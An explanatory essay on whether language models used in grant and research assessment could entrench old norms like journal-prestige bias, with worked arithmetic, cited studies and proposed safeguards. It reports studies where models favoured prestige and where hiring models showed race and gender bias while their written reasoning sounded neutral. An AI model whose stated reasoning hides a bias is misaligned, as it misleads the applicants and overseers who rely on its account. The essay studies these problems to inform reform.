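The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) are for researchers, universities and funders throughout Europe. Their four principles are to consider whether AI is the best tool, remain accountable, protect confidential information, and be open about using AI. None of them covers what a model should count as good research. The NIH's ban keeps models' preferences out of its reviews as long as reviewers obey it, but this is a side effect of protecting applicants' ideas.

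The rules against judging by prestige are in other documents, such as DORA and the CoARA agreement, which assume a human assessor. UKRI has signed DORA, so its human reviewers should already disregard which journals an applicant has published in. Its AI policy bans models from assessing applications, so it doesn't currently need a matching rule for them. If the retrospective trial leads to live use, UKRI will have to decide whether the model may see applicants' universities and the journals they published in, and how it should use that information.

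## Could models fix old norms in institutions, and can the norms be changed?

Lock-in occurs when a standard persists because people have built systems and incentives around it, even when they would now reject it. Suppose a foundation finds that its model adds half a point for a paper in *Nature*. If it can stop this by editing the prompt before the next call for applications, the problem is a correctable bias rather than lock-in. The foundation would be locked in if its board voted to ignore journal names and the preference persisted. This could happen if the model had learned from old awards, applicants had learned to write for it, and nobody on the staff still ranked applications by hand.

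Nobody seems to have observed language models causing long-run lock-in at an institution. The evidence so far consists of theory, simulations and short experiments. Audits have found that models are biased toward famous journals, but a biased model doesn't necessarily cause lock-in. Lock-in can also happen without a language model, as the impact factors in universities' promotion documents suggest. To demonstrate that a model caused it, researchers would have to follow an institution that rejected a standard and show that its model kept the standard in force.

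### How much of an advantage carries over

In an example with invented numbers, researchers at famous universities hold 70% of a funder's awards but would hold 50% on merit. Past awards influence the next round, perhaps because a model learns from them. If each round keeps 80% of the previous round's excess over 50%, the famous universities' percentage share after *n* rounds is 50 + 20 × 0.8ⁿ, or about 57% after five rounds.

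| Excess carried over each round | Share after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 51% | 50% |
| 80% | 66% | 57% | 52% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 105% | 71% | 76% | 83% |

Below 100%, the advantage fades even if nobody acts. At 100% it never falls, and above 100% it grows. A slow fade can still do a lot of harm, because five rounds take five years in an annual call but at least 35 years in an exercise as infrequent as the REF.

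The carry-over is the excess in one round divided by the excess in the round before, so estimating it requires knowing the merit share, which is the share that merit alone would give. If the share falls from 70% to 66%, the carry-over is 80% if the merit share is 50%, but 60% if the merit share is 60%. A funder could estimate the merit share by having several experts score a sample of blinded applications, although the experts might share the old preference. The funder would also need to make many awards, because for a foundation with 20 fellowships a year, a fall of 4 points is less than one fellowship.

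Famous universities may also keep their advantage for reasons unrelated to the model, such as better laboratories. To isolate the model's effect, a funder could tune one copy on its real past awards and another on a version of that record adjusted to give the favoured group 50% of awards, then run both on the same new applications. If the first copy gave the group 62% of awards and the second gave it 54%, the model would be carrying over 8 of the 20 points separating the two records, or 40%. The funder would have to follow applicants for several rounds to learn how they respond.

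### Models chosen or tuned to match past decisions

A funder can preserve an old standard without training a model on old awards. If it compares several models with its past panel scores and picks the closest match, it selects for whatever the panels preferred. For example, reviewers of the 1994 Swedish fellowship applications favoured men, so a model that matched their scores perfectly would have favoured men too.

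In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, the models' scores for those applications correlated only weakly with the reviewers' scores (0.22 on average) and somewhat more with each other's (0.34). Part of that difference is probably because each model's score was an average of five runs, which reduces noise. But the models may also share a standard that the reviewers didn't have, in which case relying on the models would replace the old norm with a new one that is just as hard to remove.

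Once a funder uses a model, the model's choices enter the record that the next model learns from. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, analyse a similar loop between a model and its users. Each user has some evidence of their own about an unknown quantity. The model learns from the users' opinions, and the users then treat its answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. They therefore count their own opinions twice, and the model learns the result. The group settles on a false belief if

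(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where *N* − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is the weight the model gives each user's opinion, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives the model's. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. Like the illustration with awards, this model has a tipping point at 1, but it describes beliefs, so its numbers can't be applied to funding.

Qiu and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 Nano to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority that had summarised their own opinions. On all four topics tested, opinions converged near one extreme. The simulated people received no new evidence, which probably made convergence easier.

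Qiu and colleagues' data on real ChatGPT conversations are mixed. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. Variety tended to drop after model updates, but when they followed individual users, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant fall. They mention science as a field where authors and reviewers who both use models could entrench the models' biases, and say that this still needs a strong empirical demonstration.

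### Many institutions using similar models

The most common objection to algorithmic monoculture is that someone the shared algorithm rejects will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without a job whether employers use one algorithm or many. When employers share an algorithm, the second employer hires the candidate ranked second, because the first employer has already hired the top candidate. With three candidates and two employers, a given candidate goes without a job in 2 of the 6 possible rankings under one algorithm and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings under two, which is a third of cases either way.

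This reply depends on successful candidates leaving the pool, which normally happens in hiring but may not happen with grants. Suppose five foundations each award 20 fellowships and the same 600 people apply to all of them. If nobody may hold more than one fellowship, 100 people get one, however many models the foundations use. If people may hold several and all five foundations use the same model, the same 20 people win all 100 fellowships. With five unrelated rankings, about 94 people would win at least one. Limiting how many awards a person can hold would therefore solve most of this problem without changing the models.

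If every available model prefers *Nature* authors, the same kind of applicant will win even when foundations use different models. In tests by Alemohammad and colleagues, models from different companies largely agreed about which papers to cite, so buying from several suppliers may add less variety than it seems to.

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Several different algorithms can correct each other's mistakes, while a single one tends to favour predictable candidates over unusual ones who might turn out to be excellent. Combining many algorithms into one could solve this, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether that is practical.

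Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even when it is more accurate than each decision-maker alone. In an invented example, two funders each make one award, and three people apply, two equally strong and one weak. A model ranks the weak applicant first 10% of the time, second 30% and last 60%. If both funders use the same ranking, the top two applicants get the awards, and the weak applicant is one of them 40% of the time.

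Suppose the funders instead use independent panels, each slightly less accurate than the model. Each panel ranks the weak applicant first 12% of the time, second 32% and last 56%. The first panel picks the weak applicant 12% of the time. Otherwise, the second panel prefers the weak applicant to the remaining strong one 28% of the time (12% plus half of 32%). The weak applicant therefore gets a grant about 37% of the time (0.12 + 0.88 × 0.28), compared with 40% under the model. The second funder gains more from an independent opinion than it loses from the lower accuracy.

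The loss may be small in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market. These theoretical results concern the quality and distribution of choices in simplified markets, and don't show whether a preference for prestige would last.

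A shared model would also remove some human disagreement that isn't worth keeping. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) analyzes expert ratings on H1 Connect and attributes 25% of the variation to differences between judges and only about 15% to the papers and journals together. If one model replaced the judges, a paper's rating would no longer depend on whether it happened to get a harsh or generous judge. Differences in how much weight judges gave to journal prestige explained less than 1% of the variation, so a shared model would remove little diversity on that question.

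### Writing for the model

People change what they write when they know how an institution will judge them. Thelwall (2025), in *Research quality evaluation by AI in the era of large language models*, compares the incentives that different evaluation methods create. Expert review mostly rewards work that meets the stated definition of quality. Impact factors encourage authors to aim for high-impact journals. Model scores may encourage authors to oversell their work in abstracts, because models seem to rely heavily on what authors claim there.

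Journals could have the same incentive. If an average model score replaced the impact factor, an editor could raise a journal's standing by letting authors exaggerate. Abstracts would then become less reliable, and the scores might become less accurate.

This is a prediction, and Thelwall is less worried in another paper from the same year, *Responsible Uses of Large Language Models for Research Evaluation* (2025). Thelwall expects authors to try writing for models but doubts that it will work well, because referees should catch unsupported claims and the many models differ and keep changing. The main harm would be the authors' wasted time.

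Those protections are weaker for grant applications. If a model screens applications before anyone reads them, no referee has checked their claims. The funder may also use a single model for the whole call, and applicants who find out which one can test drafts on it. Thelwall and colleagues say funders should consider effects such as applicants writing for AI instead of experts.

Successful applicants then have a reason to defend the system they have learned to satisfy. If a later model is trained on their applications, the rewarded phrases will also be more common among the winners in its training data. This may entrench a preference for confident prose, which reformers would have no more reason to like than the old preference for famous journals.

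### Staff who stop disagreeing

This mechanism has the least evidence. None of the studies of models in research assessment measured whether staff get worse at judging applications after years of relying on a model.

At the "la Caixa" Foundation, the people who check the algorithms' suggested rejections reversed 38% of them in one round. If that rate fell to 5% over ten years, the algorithms could have improved, or the checkers could have stopped looking closely. To find out which, the foundation could occasionally mix applications that a panel had rated highly in with the suggested rejections and count how many the checkers decided not to reject.

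Staff who still have the skill to disagree with a model can lose the authority to do so. An officer who overrules the model has to justify the decision, but one who accepts its ranking usually doesn't. This matters most when a field's needs change. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that human experts may be more open than models to an emerging problem, such as a new virus, and better at considering the need to protect diversity or promising young researchers.

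A second model may be a poor replacement for a person who can object. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, a model acting as editor read the full manuscript and two model-written reviews, then decided whether to accept the manuscript. Its decisions matched the conference's for 60.6% of the pairs of reviews. Accepting every manuscript with an average review score of at least 6 did equally well, so there is no sign that the extra model improved the decisions.

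### Changing the standard by instruction

Reformers have some reason to prefer a model to a committee. DORA has been trying to change committees' habits since 2012, but an officer can change a model's prompt in a minute and apply the new standard to all 600 applications. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when outcomes come directly from one algorithm's ranking.

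This works only if the model follows the new instruction. The obvious test is to repeat the comparison between *Nature* and an obscure journal while telling the model to ignore journal names. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache gave no such instruction because they wanted to measure default behaviour, and no one seems to have published such a test. In an opinion paper, Thelwall calls the use of prompts that stress the need to be unbiased "an unexplored area" in research evaluation.

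The closest evidence is discouraging. Telling models to ignore a source mostly failed in Khan and colleagues' tests on news stories and online sellers. *When AI reviews science* shows that one sentence about a laboratory's standing can shift a paper's score, so prompts do affect how models treat prestige. But adding a preference may be much easier than removing one.

Corporate hiring offers a more thorough test. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models CVs that differed only in signs of the candidate's race or gender, along with one of four warnings against bias. The models showed little bias in simple tests. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, differences in interview rates reached 12%. The models consistently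 favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Their written reasoning sounded neutral and didn't reveal the bias.

Race and gender differ from journal prestige, and developers have worked much harder on them. But the result is still a reason for concern in the fellowship case, where the foundation's panel also reads only the top 10%. An instruction to ignore journals might work on a few short sample files and then fail in the real call.

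### More detailed criteria

An evaluator could describe good research in more detail instead of telling the model what to ignore. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) tested this in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, using papers presented at major finance meetings in 2024. GPT-4o scored each paper overall and on originality, significance, correctness and exposition. The researchers then checked which papers appeared in one of the top three finance journals within two years.

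Papers that scored one standard deviation higher overall were 44% more likely to appear in those journals, after controls for the authors' reputation. The scores for correctness and exposition predicted publication, but those for originality and significance didn't. GPT-5 showed the same pattern.

The researchers then had GPT-4o read a guide for referees before each paper. The guide explains that most submitted papers are correct and that decisions often depend on importance. The originality and significance scores still had no predictive value, and the overall score stopped predicting publication. Lu and colleagues conclude that models can check whether research is correct but can't judge its importance.

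That conclusion is a little too strong. Only about 18 of the 276 papers in the main analysis reached the top three journals, so the test could easily miss a modest improvement. The test also measures success by where papers were published. If a model judged importance well but differently from the editors of those three prestigious journals, its significance scores would look useless here. Reformers also have reason to doubt that models should agree with those editors.

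Longer criteria didn't clearly help with grants either. Thelwall and colleagues compared a short task description with a longer one that set out the funder's criteria. In all four funding calls, the longer version made Gemma 3 27B's scores higher and less spread out. Averaging both versions' results usually matched reviewers best, and neither version consistently matched panel members better. For published papers, *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* uses the standard REF prompt because an earlier study had tried variations without improving the results.

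Detailed instructions helped one Gemini model find far more errors in astrophysics papers. Prompts may therefore be effective at getting a model to run more checks but much less effective at changing what it treats as important. Moving away from journal prestige requires some of both kinds of change.

### Editing or retuning the model

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the models internally. They measured a model's average internal activity on texts about two groups, such as Black and white candidates, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction that represents race. As the model judged a CV, they moved its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. In the realistic tests, this kept the difference in interview rates below 2.5%, and usually below 1%. General knowledge test scores fell by less than 0.5% for two models and by 1%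 to 3.7% for Gemma 3 models.

Researchers could try the same method with famous and obscure journals. This would probably be harder because the two groups differ in topic, style and to some extent quality, so removing the difference could also damage legitimate judgment. The method also needs access to the model's internals. A funder that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has that access, but one that rents a commercial model usually doesn't.

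No study seems to have retuned a model to stop it from rewarding journal prestige. Fine-tuning can change a model's verdicts on papers, but in the experiment with H1 Connect it brought them closer to citation counts. Macharla Vasu and colleagues suspect that tuning can hide a preference without removing it, and they add that even small biases can matter when repeated over many review cycles and careers.

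Basu and Chakraborty tried a cycle of testing and repair that leaves the model itself unchanged. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, swapping irrelevant details changed 6.0% of decisions. Their form and fixed rules reduced this to 1.7%. They then looked for entries in the form that still let irrelevant details through and revised the instructions, which reduced it to 1.3%, from five changed decisions out of 300 to four. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the form and fixed rules.

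A model's standard is therefore quick to rewrite on paper, but there is little evidence so far that the rewritten standard governs its verdicts.

### Safeguards

Publishing the criteria mainly protects people's ability to disagree with decisions. If a funder publishes its criteria, the exact prompt and the model's name, applicants and staff can compare a decision with the rules. Thelwall notes that they could also rerun the evaluation, although random variation would change some scores. Publication doesn't reveal what the model learned in training, and it makes it easier for applicants to write for the model. The funder could make this harder by publishing the criteria from the start and the prompt only after the call closes.

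Regular audits with swapped labels are the best defence against preferences inherited from training or past decisions, and *Prestige over merit* recommends them for this reason. They also take fairly few resources. Suppose the foundation scores all 600 applications twice, once with a famous journal's name and once with an obscure one, and the gap between an application's two scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The standard error of the average gap is then 0.5 / √600, or about 0.02, so the audit would usually detect a journal effect as small as 0.06 points.

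The foundation would have to repeat the audit whenever it changed the model or the prompt. For example, the two models in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* showed no preference for prestigious institutions, but several other models favored them. The hiring experiments also suggest that the foundation should audit the complete system, including the instruction to select the top 10%. Even a thorough audit will miss preferences that don't depend on the swapped labels, such as favoring certain topics.

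If staff have stopped disagreeing with the model, letting applicants appeal to a person helps, but only if that person can overturn the model's decision and reads the application before seeing the score. Appeals don't catch weak applications that the model wrongly favoured, and applicants who don't know that a model rejected them can't appeal. CRANE's applicants got a new review only after public protest. If the funder kept the results of appeals, it would also have human judgments that don't simply repeat the model's.

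The most direct way to address lock-in is to give a scoring rule an expiry date, so that it ends unless someone makes the case for keeping it. Normally a rule stays in force until someone argues against it. Before renewing the rule, the funder could have people judge a new sample of applications without the model's scores and correct any advantage they found. In the illustration with a carry-over of 105%, halving the excess every five rounds would reduce it from 20 points to about 13 after the first correction and 8 after the second, even though it grew between corrections.

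Researchers also need some stability. Thelwall imagines someone who has 20 papers rated excellent, but only five after a new model replaces the old one. He suggests that long-running evaluations could fix a score at a particular date. A funder can provide stability and still change its norms if it leaves past awards alone but doesn't use the old scores to judge new applications or train the next model.

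None of the four safeguards does much about many institutions using similar models. To address that, funders would have to let human panels choose some awards without a model, or fund some applications at random from those that pass a basic check.
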